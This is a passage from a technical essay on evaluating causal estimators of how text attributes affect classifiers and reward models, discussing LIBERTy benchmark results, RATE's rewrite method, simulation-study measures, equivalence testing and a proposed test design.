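| Matching on the other attributes | 0.45 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.76 |

The matching methods search a set of existing texts for the three that are most similar to the original and have the desired attribute value, then use the classifier's predictions for those. Fine-tuned matching measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same outcome as the classifiers. For the method in the first row, the language model Gemini-1.5-Pro edits the original text, and the estimate is the prediction for the edited text minus the prediction for the original.

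Toker and colleagues report that the ranking was reversed on CEBaB, where an earlier study by Gat and colleagues found that counterfactuals written by a language model beat matching. Their explanation is that people and language models both make small edits to the existing text, so a test against human edits measures how well a model imitates a human editor. LIBERTy's reference texts come from the generating process itself, so an editor who doesn't know that process can only guess what it would produce.

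A simpler explanation for part of fine-tuned matching's lead may be that, when the classifier is DeBERTa, the method uses a near copy of it to decide which texts are similar. Its error distance is 0.16 with DeBERTa but 0.48 with GPT-4o, while the error distance for the edited texts rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. On the job applications with GPT-4o, the edited texts had the lowest error distance of any method, 0.43 against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching.

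The results for average effects, which are closer to what RATE estimates, also depend on the classifier and the data. Toker and colleagues ranked the attributes by average effect size and counted how many pairs each method ordered correctly. With GPT-4o on the nurse interviews, the edited texts and fine-tuned matching each ordered 20 of 21 pairs correctly. On the job applications, the edited texts ordered 21 of 28 correctly and fine-tuned matching 18. But on the disease data, the edited texts ordered 12 of 21 correctly, compared with 20 for fine-tuned matching.

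### Direct and total effects

Another possible reason for the edited texts' poor results is that an edit measures a different quantity from the one the benchmark requires. A total effect includes every change that the attribute causes in other attributes, while a direct effect holds those attributes fixed.

The two nurses show how far apart these can be. With department $D$, age $A$, race $R$, licence $L$, tenure $T$ and seniority $S$, the equation for the risk of violence is

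$$Y = \text{round}\big(0.8 + 0.5G + 0.5D - 0.2(S + T + L + R + A) + \varepsilon_Y\big).$$

Changing the nurse from a man to a woman directly lowers the risk by 0.5 before rounding. The move to intensive care lowers $D$ by 1 and the risk by another 0.5, so the total effect is a fall of 1.0. A rewriter told to change only the gender would keep the nurse in the psychiatric department. Even a perfect rewrite of this kind would capture only half of the fall, and LIBERTy would count the missing half as an error.

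Researchers who study how texts affect readers usually want the direct effect. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the typical aim as the effect of one treatment with all others held constant. Since that effect may depend on the values of the other attributes, the paper averages it over a distribution of those values that the researcher chooses. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) likewise distinguishes changing the property that a reader perceives from assigning a label, which may change other properties too. RATE also estimates a direct effect. If longer responses tend to be more formal, its target is the effect of length with formality held fixed.

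### How much of the gap this explains

The disease data suggest that the difference in target isn't the main reason for the edited texts' poor results. If it were, the edited texts should do best where changes don't spread. Five of the seven symptoms in the disease data, including fever and dizziness, affect no other attribute, so their direct and total effects are the same. Yet the edited texts do worst on these data, where their error distance exceeds that of fine-tuned matching by 0.31, compared with 0.15 on the nurse interviews and 0.17 on the job applications.

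The third row of the table is further evidence. That method finds texts whose other attributes all match the original's, and allows one mismatch only if no perfect match exists. Its target is therefore close to the direct effect, but it does better than the edited texts on all three datasets.

Toker and colleagues also tried four ways of instructing Gemini, using the job applications and the three trained classifiers.

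| Instruction | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the target attribute | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| "Fix all" | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Keep the target's causes fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Keep its causes fixed and name what it affects | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The instruction to change only the target is the closest to what a rewrite estimator uses, and it did worst on both measures, as one would expect if part of the error came from the difference in target. The results for "fix all" don't contradict this, because its printed prompt lists the attributes and includes the statement that some "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency". This permits the change to spread, although the instruction is described as keeping every other attribute fixed. Toker and colleagues call the last instruction the best and use it in all their other experiments, although "fix all" had better averages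 in their own results.

The choice of instruction matters much less than the choice of method. On the same data and with the same classifiers, fine-tuned matching has an error distance of 0.28 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79. Allowing changes to spread closes only a small part of the gap between methods. Gemini may also have predicted the consequences badly, since it was given the attributes that could change but not the equations, so a prompt is a weaker test than the disease data. Together, the three checks suggest that the difference in target contributes to the gap on the nurse interviews and job applications but is not its main cause.

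### What the result means for RATE

The first row shows results for single rewriting, which compares an original with an edited version, so they include any effect of Gemini's style. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the reference counterfactuals and the texts used for matching, and only the edited texts contain Gemini's wording. This difference may affect the output of the classifiers trained on GPT-4o's texts. Double rewriting, the method used by RATE, was not tested. It would compare two Gemini rewrites, which would remove this error if Gemini's style had the same effect on both.

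The benchmark could test this with a small change. In the third step, the experimenter would keep all other attributes at their original values instead of recalculating them, so the new text would give a direct effect. For nine of the 22 attributes, the existing pairs already work, because those attributes affect no others. They are the five symptoms, the nurses' department and seniority, and the applicants' volunteering and certificates. GPT-4o's unrequested changes, such as a new career history, would still be part of the reference effect. A researcher who found a gap between RATE and the benchmark would have to read the pairs to see whether the rewriter or the reference text caused it.

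### How closely trained models match the equations

The benchmark can also show whether a model has learned the effects in its training data. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the classifier's probabilities, then average over the pairs for each attribute. They calculate the same quantity for the true outcome by simulating the equations. The disease data have no true values to compare with, because in those data the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the disease.

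| Attribute | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: gender | 1.271 | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| Nurses: age | 1.154 | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
| Nurses: department | 1.232 | 0.595 | 0.569 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 |
| Nurses: race | 0.484 | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
| Applicants: education | 1.357 | 1.297 | 1.143 | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 |
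| Applicants: experience | 0.866 | 0.285 | 0.168 | 0.756 | 0.381 | 0.727 |
| Applicants: volunteering | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.066 | 0.335 | 0.349 | 0.251 |

DeBERTa came close to the true effect of a nurse's gender but learned less than half the effect of the department. Qwen was the closest of the three trained models on the nurse interviews, missing the true effect by 0.10 on average over the seven attributes. On the job applications, DeBERTa was closer than Qwen, missing by 0.18 on average compared with 0.22.

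Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model had learned the effects. On the job applications, T5 was the most accurate of the three models, with 70% of its predictions correct, but its effects were the furthest from the true ones. Qwen's effects were closer, although only 49% of its predictions were correct. An experimenter who introduces an effect through training data therefore can't assume that an accurate model has learned it at full strength.

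The measure ignores the direction of a change, so a model that reacted to gender in exactly the wrong way could have a perfect figure. It also counts changes caused by incidental rewording. Llama's figures for the seven nurse attributes all lie between 0.208 and 0.227, which is surprisingly uniform for attributes as different as race and seniority. Its predictions may have changed mostly because GPT-4o had rewritten the interview. A useful control would be to alter an irrelevant detail in GPT-4o's prompt and measure how much the predictions change.

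Toker and colleagues suggest that Llama and GPT-4o react weakly to demographic attributes because their developers trained them to. This explanation fits most of the figures, but GPT-4o reacted more strongly to the nurses' race than the equations justify.

### Steering the model that writes the text

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, instead generate varied texts using sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as insults or Marxism. They amplify one feature at 25 different strengths while the model writes. The treatment is whether the feature is strong or weak in the finished text.

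These texts are not exact counterfactuals either, because amplifying the insult feature can change a text's position as well as its tone. In one example, the model writes a council member's response to a speaker who calls for a ban on leaf blowers. Without amplification, the response supports the ban. With a little amplification, it politely raises objections, and with more, it insults the speaker.

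The treatment adds 5 points on average to a simulated outcome, so the true effect is known. Feldman and colleagues estimated it by adjusting for each text's embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The full embedding predicts almost perfectly whether the feature is strong or weak, so the two groups had no comparable texts, and the estimates were off by about 4 points. They therefore subtracted the part of each number that the treatment predicts, which reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.6 points, depending on the language model. They left out features that responded poorly to steering, and for one model the average error on those was 379 points.

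The test favours the method, because Feldman and colleagues built the simulated outcome from the same adjusted embeddings that their estimator uses. Subtracting the predictable part makes the averages of these embeddings nearly equal in the two groups. If the outcome is a linear function of the embeddings, almost no confounding remains, and the naive estimator would also return about 5.

A simulation by Neubrander and colleagues shows what can happen when the confounders are set independently of the adjustment. They generated documents from a topic model, a simple statistical model of which words occur together, with a true effect of 0.5. The naive estimate was off by 0.110. They then tried LEACE, which removes every linear trace of the treatment from a text's representation. This closely resembles the subtraction that Feldman and colleagues use. The error was still 0.110, because LEACE had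 also removed the information needed to adjust for confounding. When they deleted only the words that define the treatment and adjusted for the rest of the text, the error fell to about 0.009.

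## Measuring how well the known effect is recovered

A single estimate is weak evidence about an estimator. If the planted effect is 0.50 and the estimator returns 0.46, the gap could come from chance variation in that dataset or from a fault that would recur in every dataset. An experimenter can distinguish the two by repeating the test on new datasets and comparing the estimates.

### Four measures and their simulation errors

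*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) gives the standard account of how to measure how well an estimator recovers a known effect. Let $\tau$ be the planted effect, $\hat{\tau}_j$ the estimate in repetition $j$, and $\bar{\tau}$ the average estimate over all $M$ repetitions.

| Measure | Formula | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $\bar{\tau} - \tau$ | $s / \sqrt{M}$ |
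| Spread | $s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1} \sum_j (\hat{\tau}_j - \bar{\tau})^2}$ | $s / \sqrt{2(M-1)}$ |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{M} \sum_j (\hat{\tau}_j - \tau)^2}$ | $\frac{1}{2\,\text{RMSE}} \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j [(\hat{\tau}_j - \tau)^2 - \text{RMSE}^2]^2}{M(M-1)}}$ |
| Coverage | Share $C$ of confidence intervals that contain $\tau$ | $\sqrt{C(1-C)/M}$ |

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the true effect, and spread is how much the estimates vary around their average. The squared RMSE is almost exactly the squared bias plus the squared spread. Coverage is how often the intervals an estimator reports contain the true effect, which should be in 95% of repetitions for 95% intervals.

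The last column gives the simulation error because the measures are themselves estimates. Simulation error is how much a measure would typically vary if the whole test were run again with new random draws. Morris and colleagues give a formula for the simulation error of the mean squared error, and dividing the result by twice the RMSE converts it to the simulation error of the RMSE. Morris and colleagues also reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of a statistics journal, and 93 did not mention simulation error.

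Suppose each dataset in a test has 400 text pairs whose score differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each estimate is then $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. The planted effect is 0.50, and over 200 repetitions the estimates average 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bias is −0.04 with a simulation error of 0.0035, so it is clearly not due to chance variation across the 200 repetitions. The RMSE is 0.064, with a simulation error of about 0.003.

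Each 95% interval extends 0.098 on either side of its estimate, so it contains 0.50 only if the estimate is between 0.402 and 0.598. The lower limit is 1.16 standard deviations below the average estimate, and the upper limit is 2.76 above it. If the estimates are normally distributed, about 87% of them fall between these limits, so coverage is about 87% instead of 95%.

### Why more data can make the intervals worse

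With 10,000 pairs in each dataset, the standard error falls to 0.01 and the RMSE to 0.041, so the estimates are better. But the intervals now extend only 0.02 on either side of the estimate, and an estimate has to be 2.04 standard deviations above average for its interval to reach 0.50. Coverage drops to about 2% because the intervals are narrower and the bias has not changed.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which ordinary regression was off by about 0.31 at every sample size. RATE would also have an error that persisted as the sample grew if its rewriter's errors depended on the direction of the rewrite. Reber and colleagues calculate their 95% intervals using a normal approximation, which they justify by their large samples. These intervals account for random variation in which texts are in the dataset, but not for systematic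 errors in the rewrites.

The sample size can also change which of two estimators has the lower RMSE. At 400 pairs, the biased estimator above has an RMSE of 0.064, while an unbiased one with a spread of 0.08 has an RMSE of 0.080. At 10,000 pairs, the unbiased estimator has the lower RMSE, 0.016 against 0.041. The order changes at just under 1,000 pairs. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend testing a range of sample sizes whenever RMSE or coverage is among the measures.

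A small spread doesn't by itself make an estimator good, either. As they point out, halving every estimate also halves the spread. In the example, the spread would fall to 0.025 and the average estimate to 0.23.

Good coverage can hide a bias too. In a worked example by Morris and colleagues on survival times in a clinical trial, one method had a bias of 0.049 when the true effect was −0.5. Its 95% intervals still contained the true effect 96.0% of the time, because the method overestimated its standard errors by 11.5%. To separate bias from wrong interval width, they propose counting how many intervals contain the average estimate instead of the true effect. In the example that share was 97.2%, a sign that the intervals were too wide. For the estimator with a planted effect of 0.50 it would be 95%, so the intervals have the right width and only the bias lowers their coverage.

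### How many repetitions

Rearranging the formula for the simulation error of coverage gives the number of repetitions. To measure a coverage of about 95% with a simulation error of half a percentage point, an experimenter needs

$$M = \frac{95 \times 5}{0.5^2} = 1{,}900.$$

If the true coverage were 87%, the same precision would take about 4,500 repetitions, and in the worst case, a coverage of 50%, it would take 10,000. Estimating bias takes far fewer repetitions. If the estimates have a spread of 0.05, 100 repetitions give a simulation error of 0.005. The 200 repetitions in the example leave a simulation error of 2.4 points in the coverage, which is too large to tell 94% from 95% but small enough to show that 87% is too low.

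The estimates are worth plotting before any calculation. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure for analysing trials that was unbiased even though almost none of its estimates were close to the truth. The estimates formed two clusters at equal distances on either side of it. The same could happen in a test that pools two rewriters, if one raises the estimate by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1.

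### Showing that an effect is absent

When the planted effect is zero, an interval that includes zero is not enough to count as a success, because a wide interval can include both zero and large effects. Lin and colleagues' intervals for the weight-loss drugs included both. If including zero were enough, an experimenter could make any estimator pass by using very little data.

The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a statistically nonsignificant result. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Between 36% and 63% of those estimates failed even lenient tests of whether the effect was practically zero.

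An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest error that would not matter in practice. The estimator passes only if the data rule out errors larger than the margin in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. Lakens distinguishes four outcomes, which the table illustrates for a true effect of zero and a margin of 0.05.

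| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.010 to 0.030 | −0.006 to 0.026 | Practically zero |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.014 to 0.046 | Not exactly zero, but small enough |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.080 to 0.120 | 0.084 to 0.116 | Too large |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.068 to 0.128 | −0.052 to 0.112 | Undecided |

Under the usual rule, the last row would pass and the second would fail, although both have the same estimate and the second is much better evidence that the error is small.

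This test requires a larger sample. For paired texts, a perfect estimator has an 80% chance of passing with about $8.6/\Delta^2$ pairs, where $\Delta$ is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the differences in score. A margin of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 860 pairs, and one of 0.05 requires about 3,400. With the 400 pairs of the earlier example, no single estimate could pass at 0.05, because half the width of the 90% interval is more than the margin.

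The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) notes that a margin that is too small makes the test weak, that one that is too large makes a pass meaningless, and that nobody knows how much bias comes from choosing it afterwards. Equivalence testing also works for a nonzero planted effect if the experimenter tests the bias instead of the effect. In the example with 200 repetitions, the 90% interval for the bias runs from −0.046 to −0.034. The estimator passes with a margin of 0.05 but fails with a margin of 0.03, so an experimenter who chose the margin after seeing this interval could get either result.

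Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis set the margin at the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. Researchers testing an estimator usually have a better basis. For example, if a developer would retrain a reward model over an attribute effect of 0.1 but not over a smaller one, the developer can accept an error of at most about 0.05. When an effect is only expected to be zero, the margin must also allow for the possibility that it isn't exactly zero. Reber and colleagues described RATE's estimates for the opening letter as near zero without giving a margin. If they had set a margin of 0.02 and opening words had actually shifted the average score by 0.03, a perfect estimator would have failed.

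### What counts as a repetition

All these formulas assume that the repetitions are independent. The easiest way to produce 200 datasets is to rewrite one pool of texts and draw 200 random samples from it, but those datasets are not independent. Reber and colleagues drew the datasets for each of their sweeps from one pool in this way. This suits a sweep, but the steps of the sweep are not independent.

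Morris and colleagues list as a pitfall of simulation that results from resampling a single dataset describe an imaginary population exactly like that dataset. Suppose the pool consists of 400 rewritten pairs, and each repetition draws 400 from it with replacement. The average over 200 repetitions will match the pool's own estimate with a standard error of about 0.0035. But the pool's estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so it could differ from the truth by −0.04 by chance alone. That gap would look like bias because it is about eleven times the simulation's standard error. Chance error in the pool could also offset a real bias and hide it.

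New texts with new rewrites solve this problem but leave another. If one rewriter always adds polish when it adds the attribute, it will do so in all 200 repetitions. Imagine that rewriters differ, with biases that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04. The experimenter wants to know the average bias over rewriters of this kind. With $K$ rewriters and 200 repetitions for the whole test, the standard error of that average is

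$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04^2}{K} + \frac{0.05^2}{200}}.$$

For one rewriter this is 0.040, and it stays there even with 1,900 repetitions. With two rewriters it is 0.029, and with five it is 0.018. After the first few dozen repetitions, adding another rewriter lowers it more than any number of further repetitions. The prompts and the wording of the instruction can be varied for the same reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that a correction for a reward model's bias that works on one set of audit data may not work on another, and an estimator's error may also differ from one dataset to another.

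Cost is no longer a good reason to avoid new rewrites. Reber and colleagues' $60 for rewriting 25,000 reviews twice was based on a discounted batch price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gave batch prices of $1.00 and $5.00 for GPT-6.2 Sol, so the same job would cost $48 to $60 with the same number of tokens. OpenAI charged $0.05 and $0.25 for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, which would reduce the cost to between $2.40 and $3.00. At that price, 200 repetitions with 25,000 new reviews each would cost $480 to $600, compared with $12,000 at Reber and colleagues' price.

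The RATE experiments will soon be harder to repeat exactly, because on 14 January 2027 OpenAI will shut down the version of GPT-4o that they used. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Anyone who generates new rewrites through the standard service after that date will be testing RATE with a different rewriter. That would be a useful test, but a different result would not necessarily mean that the original was wrong.

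### Size, sign and ranking

Some uses of an estimate don't require an accurate size. A researcher deciding which of twenty attributes to investigate first needs only their ranking, and someone who wants to know whether a reward model favours or penalises jargon needs only the sign. Comparing a reward model before and after a repair does require the size. Subtracting an attribute's effect from the score also requires it, because any error in the estimate stays in the corrected score. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for editing reward models, involves ranking, sign and size, since it ranks attributes by their influence on the score, then adjusts the model's dependence on each in a particular direction and by a particular amount.

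A test should therefore measure how well the estimator does the task it is meant for. Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often the amplified version scores higher, which measures the direction of an effect, and LIBERTy's order-faithfulness measures the ranking of effects, but neither measures their size.

An error that hardly matters for a large effect can reverse the sign of a small one. The bias of −0.04 at a planted effect of 0.50 has at least two possible explanations. The estimator may subtract 0.04 from every effect, for example because of leakage, or it may shrink every effect by 8% because some rewrites fail.

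| Planted effect | Average estimate if it subtracts 0.04 | Average estimate if it shrinks by 8% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| 0 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The two estimators would be indistinguishable at a planted effect of 0.50. At a planted effect of 0.05, with a spread of 0.05, the first would get the sign right in 58% of repetitions and the second in 82%. A planted effect of zero or below would also clearly distinguish them.

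An estimator can rank attributes in the wrong order when its bias differs between them. Suppose one attribute has an effect of 0.50, which the estimator underestimates by 0.04 on average, and another has an effect of 0.47, which it estimates without bias. If the errors are independent and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimator ranks the two correctly in 44% of repetitions. With 25 times as much data, it does so in only 24%, because the estimates cluster more tightly around 0.46 and 0.47, which are in the wrong order. If the estimator had instead shrunk both effects by 8%, more data would have improved the ranking, because equal shrinkage preserves the order.

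### A test for RATE

One researcher can run such a test on 25,000 film reviews, half of them over 200 words long. The target attribute $W$ is whether a review is over 200 words long, and the off-target attribute $T$ is whether it contains typos, which the experimenter adds.

| Part of the test | Settings |
|---|---|
| Weight of length, $\beta$ | −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Share of long reviews with typos, $q$ | 50%, 75% and 95%, with typos in a share $1 - q$ of short reviews |
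| Score without interaction | $\beta W - 0.6T + \varepsilon$ |
| Score with interaction | $\beta W - 0.6T - 0.2WT + \varepsilon$ |
| Rewriters | Two, from different companies |
| Repetitions | 200 separate batches of 125 reviews, half of them with a second wording of the instruction |

Each of the two rewriters has to process three versions of the reviews, one for each value of $q$. The six runs would cost $360 at the price Reber and colleagues paid. Using five weights and two scores adds no cost, because a program can apply every formula to the same rewrites. For a rewrite estimator and a score without interaction, the estimates at the five weights lie on a straight line, so zero and one other weight would be enough. The other three weights are useful for checking signs near zero and for testing estimators that fit a model to the scores.

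The naive and single-rewrite estimators serve as controls because their biases are predictable. If the rewriters correct all typos, change the length as instructed and do nothing else that affects the score, the two estimators should have biases of −0.54 and −0.27 at $q = 95\%$ for the score without interaction. If the measured biases differ from these values, the experimenter should look for a mistake in the code or check whether the rewriters left typos in.

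With interaction, the true ATE is $\beta - 0.1$ at every step, because half the reviews always have typos. RATE compares only corrected texts, so it should return $\beta$, which is 0.10 too high. For the ATT at $q = 95\%$, the error should be 0.19. RATE should therefore fail this test. If it passes, the result would need an explanation, such as the rewriter leaving typos in place.

The pass rule, applied to each rewriter separately, could require the 90% interval for the bias to lie within ±0.05 for the ATE, the ATT and the ATU, at every weight and every value of $q$ in the score without interaction. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1, the interval for the ATE extends only about 0.01 on either side of the estimated bias, so the sample is large enough. Because an estimator must pass in every condition, the rule needs no correction for the number of tests. An estimator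 whose bias exceeds the margin in even one condition has at most about a 5% chance of passing overall. Coverage should be reported in the results but left out of the rule, because in a large enough dataset even a bias well inside the margin would make coverage far too low.

The experimenter should write all of this down before requesting any rewrites, along with how they will handle refusals and failed rewrites. Quietly dropping these could change the answer, and Morris and colleagues warn that even 1% of missing results may matter when the biases of interest are tiny. They also recommend a written protocol, because a researcher can otherwise run a simulation many times and report the most favourable version. They admit that someone could write the protocol afterwards, but that person would still have to justify each choice.

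## What success on a test supports for a real reward model

Suppose RATE passes the test on film reviews, with a bias of less than 0.05 in every condition that the pass rule covers. A researcher then uses it on a real reward model and gets an effect of 0.30 for length. To conclude that the bias is also below 0.05 here, the researcher has to accept five premises:

1. The effect that the experimenter treated as known was correct.
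2. The test and the application measure the same quantity.
3. The rewriter makes the same errors on the real responses as it did on the test texts.
4. The real reward model's weights and interactions fall within the range that the experimenter tested.
5. Nobody chose the test to suit the estimator.

### What RATE found on real reward models

Reber and colleagues used RATE and the naive estimator on several of the best reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and expressed the effects in standard deviations because the models' reward scales are very different. The texts were film reviews, HelpSteer responses and answers from ELI5, a dataset of questions and long answers.

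The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' bias towards long responses may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX with a reward model that the company NCSOFT built to correct several of FsfairX's reported biases, including length. When measured with RATE, the newer model improves less on length than it does under naive evaluation, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

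The gap between the naive and RATE estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness could have two explanations. Long responses may also be better in other ways, which would inflate the naive estimate. Or some rewrites may fail to change the attribute, or to restore what an earlier rewrite removed, which would shrink RATE's estimate. The published tests can't rule out the second explanation, because none of them had a known nonzero effect. The suggestion about length bias therefore depends on GPT-4o having lengthened and shortened responses as instructed.

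Leakage might explain why RATE gave the larger estimates for sentiment, which failed rewrites can't easily explain. Reber and colleagues print ten HH-RLHF responses that GPT-4o rewrote to change their sentiment, and some of the negative versions are also worse answers. One response introduces a list of what a degree in criminal justice and human services is able to do. GPT-4o made it negative by changing "able" to "unable", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o made it positive again, the score rose to 0.109. Over the ten responses, the RATE estimate is 0.020 and the naive estimate is 0.014, and this response alone contributes about a third of RATE's figure. The problem should be smaller for film reviews, since a negative review answers the prompt as well as a positive one.

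When NCSOFT's model and the older one score the same rewrites, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels leakage only for off-target attributes that both models weight equally, and NCSOFT set out to change several weights at once. Suppose longer rewrites are also more complex, with a leakage of 0.2. The older model gives 0.4 points for length and 0.3 for complexity, and the newer one gives 0.3 and 0. RATE would then estimate length effects of 0.46 and 0.30, which overstates the improvement, because the estimated reduction is 0.16 and the true reduction is 0.10.

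Measuring effects in standard deviations complicates the comparison further, because the same effect in points is larger in standard deviations if the newer model's scores vary less. An effect of 0.5 points is 0.25 standard deviations when the scores' standard deviation is 2, and 0.31 when it is 1.6.

### The known effect is correct

This premise is easy to satisfy with a hand-written score, because the experimenter chose the weight, but harder when the experimenter uses a neural network to generate more realistic data.

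RealCause, for example, trains a network to imitate a real dataset and then uses it to generate new cases with both possible outcomes. Poinsot and colleagues checked it on IHDP, a benchmark that combines data from a real trial of specialist care for premature infants with simulated outcomes, so the true effects are known. They reproduced the published result, in which the network's average effect was off by 0.17 from a true value of 4.02. When they trained on the same simulated dataset with 20 different random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. With one seed and 100 different simulated datasets, the average error was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. For one dataset with a true effect of −0.604, the error averaged 6.2 over the seeds.

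A researcher can still calculate the true effect for such data from the generated outcomes. However, a network that misses an effect of −0.6 by six points no longer imitates the data that the test was supposed to resemble. Poinsot and colleagues also found that the best estimator under one seed could be among the worst under another.

RATE's published tests used neither a hand-written score nor a generator. The effect in those tests was expected to be only approximately zero, which is too imprecise for a margin as narrow as 0.05.

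### The test and the application measure the same quantity

An attribute effect is an average over prompts, so it can change when the prompts change. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured how the reward model Skywork-V2-8B responds to seven kinds of formatting. They used 512 prompts drawn at random from a broad mixture of public datasets, and 64 prompts that a language model wrote on one topic, how-to guides for everyday tasks. The reward model favoured only bold text on the broad mixture, but it also strongly favoured lists on the how-to prompts.

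Both results can be right. If lists add 1 point to a how-to guide and nothing to other responses, and 5% of prompts ask for such guides, the average effect over all prompts is 0.05. A developer could not learn from that average whether training would fill how-to guides with lists. Topic may not explain the whole difference between the two sets, since only one consists of synthetic prompts. Either way, an estimate is incomplete without a description of its prompts. The same reward model's preference for triple spaces also varied, appearing for most but not all topics where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

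The attribute can also be too narrow. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search found that Skywork-V2-8B scored answers about made-up events higher when they included short quotations attributed to a named official. They suspected a more general preference, so they tested a broader attribute, the inclusion of specific, plausible and false details about the event. Its effect was 2.52 points, give or take 0.51, although the language model they used as a judge preferred the responses with false details only 15.6% of the time. A developer with an accurate estimate for quotations could therefore still misjudge what to fix.

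In other work on causal algorithms, researchers have often measured one thing and drawn conclusions about another. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 91 papers that evaluated such algorithms. Fifty checked whether an algorithm had found the right arrows between variables, while only 13 checked whether it predicted the effect of an intervention. An algorithm can get most arrows right and still be wrong about the strongest effect, and in a simulation with random networks the two kinds of accuracy were only weakly related.

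For rewrite estimators, the most likely mismatch is between direct and total effects, which may partly explain why CEBaB and LIBERTy ranked edited texts and matching in opposite orders. Predicting what a language model will learn from a reward model is a further step, and Reber and colleagues say it is not clear how their estimates translate into the behaviour of a trained model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that a language model may never learn some biases, because the responses that would earn the extra reward are too unlike what it normally writes.

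### The rewriter makes the same errors

How GPT-4o rewrites a text depends on the text. When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it, and Reber and colleagues had to instruct it not to. A test on film reviews would have been unlikely to reveal this problem.

In one of the printed HH-RLHF examples, the original response asks the user what they mean by "task rabbit" and scores 0.077. The rewrite that was supposed to make it more positive instead explains what Task Rabbit is, and scores 0.108. The rewrite back to negative keeps the explanation and scores 0.094. The single-rewrite difference is 0.031, and RATE's is 0.014. RATE removes much of the error because it compares two rewrites that both contain an explanation. However, it measures the effect of sentiment in an explanation, while the original response was a request for clarification.

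The best remedy is to run the test on the responses that the researcher wants to study. The rewrites don't depend on the scores, so the same set can be used for both the test and the application. Applying a hand-written score to them shows how well the estimator recovers a known effect, and applying the real reward model gives the estimate of interest. Failed rewrites and leakage are then the same in both cases, and only the scoring differs.

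A test measures the rewriter's errors on the real responses only if the experimenter leaves the texts unaltered. Adding typos, as in the film review test, gives the rewriter something to correct that the real responses may not contain. An experimenter can run the test both ways, with added typos to see how the estimator performs under strong confounding, and without them to measure the rewriter's errors. The result also applies only to the attribute and rewriter tested. Showing that GPT-4o can change length without changing other attributes is little evidence that it can do the same with helpfulness.

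### The weights and interactions are within the tested range

A change in the outcome formula can reverse the result of a test, even when the texts stay the same. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) showed this with IHDP, a benchmark of 747 infants with 25 facts about each. Researchers use it to test how well a method estimates the effect for each kind of infant. In an influential comparison, the average error was 0.88 for TARNet, a neural network, and 3.8 for causal forest, a method built from decision trees.

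Curth and colleagues traced much of this gap to the formula for the simulated outcomes. With $x$ for the facts about an infant, the average outcomes without and with treatment are

$$\mu_0(x) = e^{(x + A)\beta}, \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega,$$

where $\beta$ holds the weights and $A$ and $\omega$ are constants for each simulated dataset. TARNet predicts both outcomes and subtracts one from the other. Causal forest estimates the difference directly, which helps when the difference is simpler than the outcomes. Here it is not, because one outcome is exponential and the other is linear. Curth and colleagues then added $\mu_0(x)$ to the outcome with treatment, which makes the difference linear. Causal forest now did best throughout, on the same infants with the same treatments.

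How researchers averaged the errors also mattered. Across 100 simulated versions of IHDP, the standard deviation of the true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. A few extreme versions, where the forests did worst, therefore dominated the average. The forests beat the neural networks in versions where the effects varied little.

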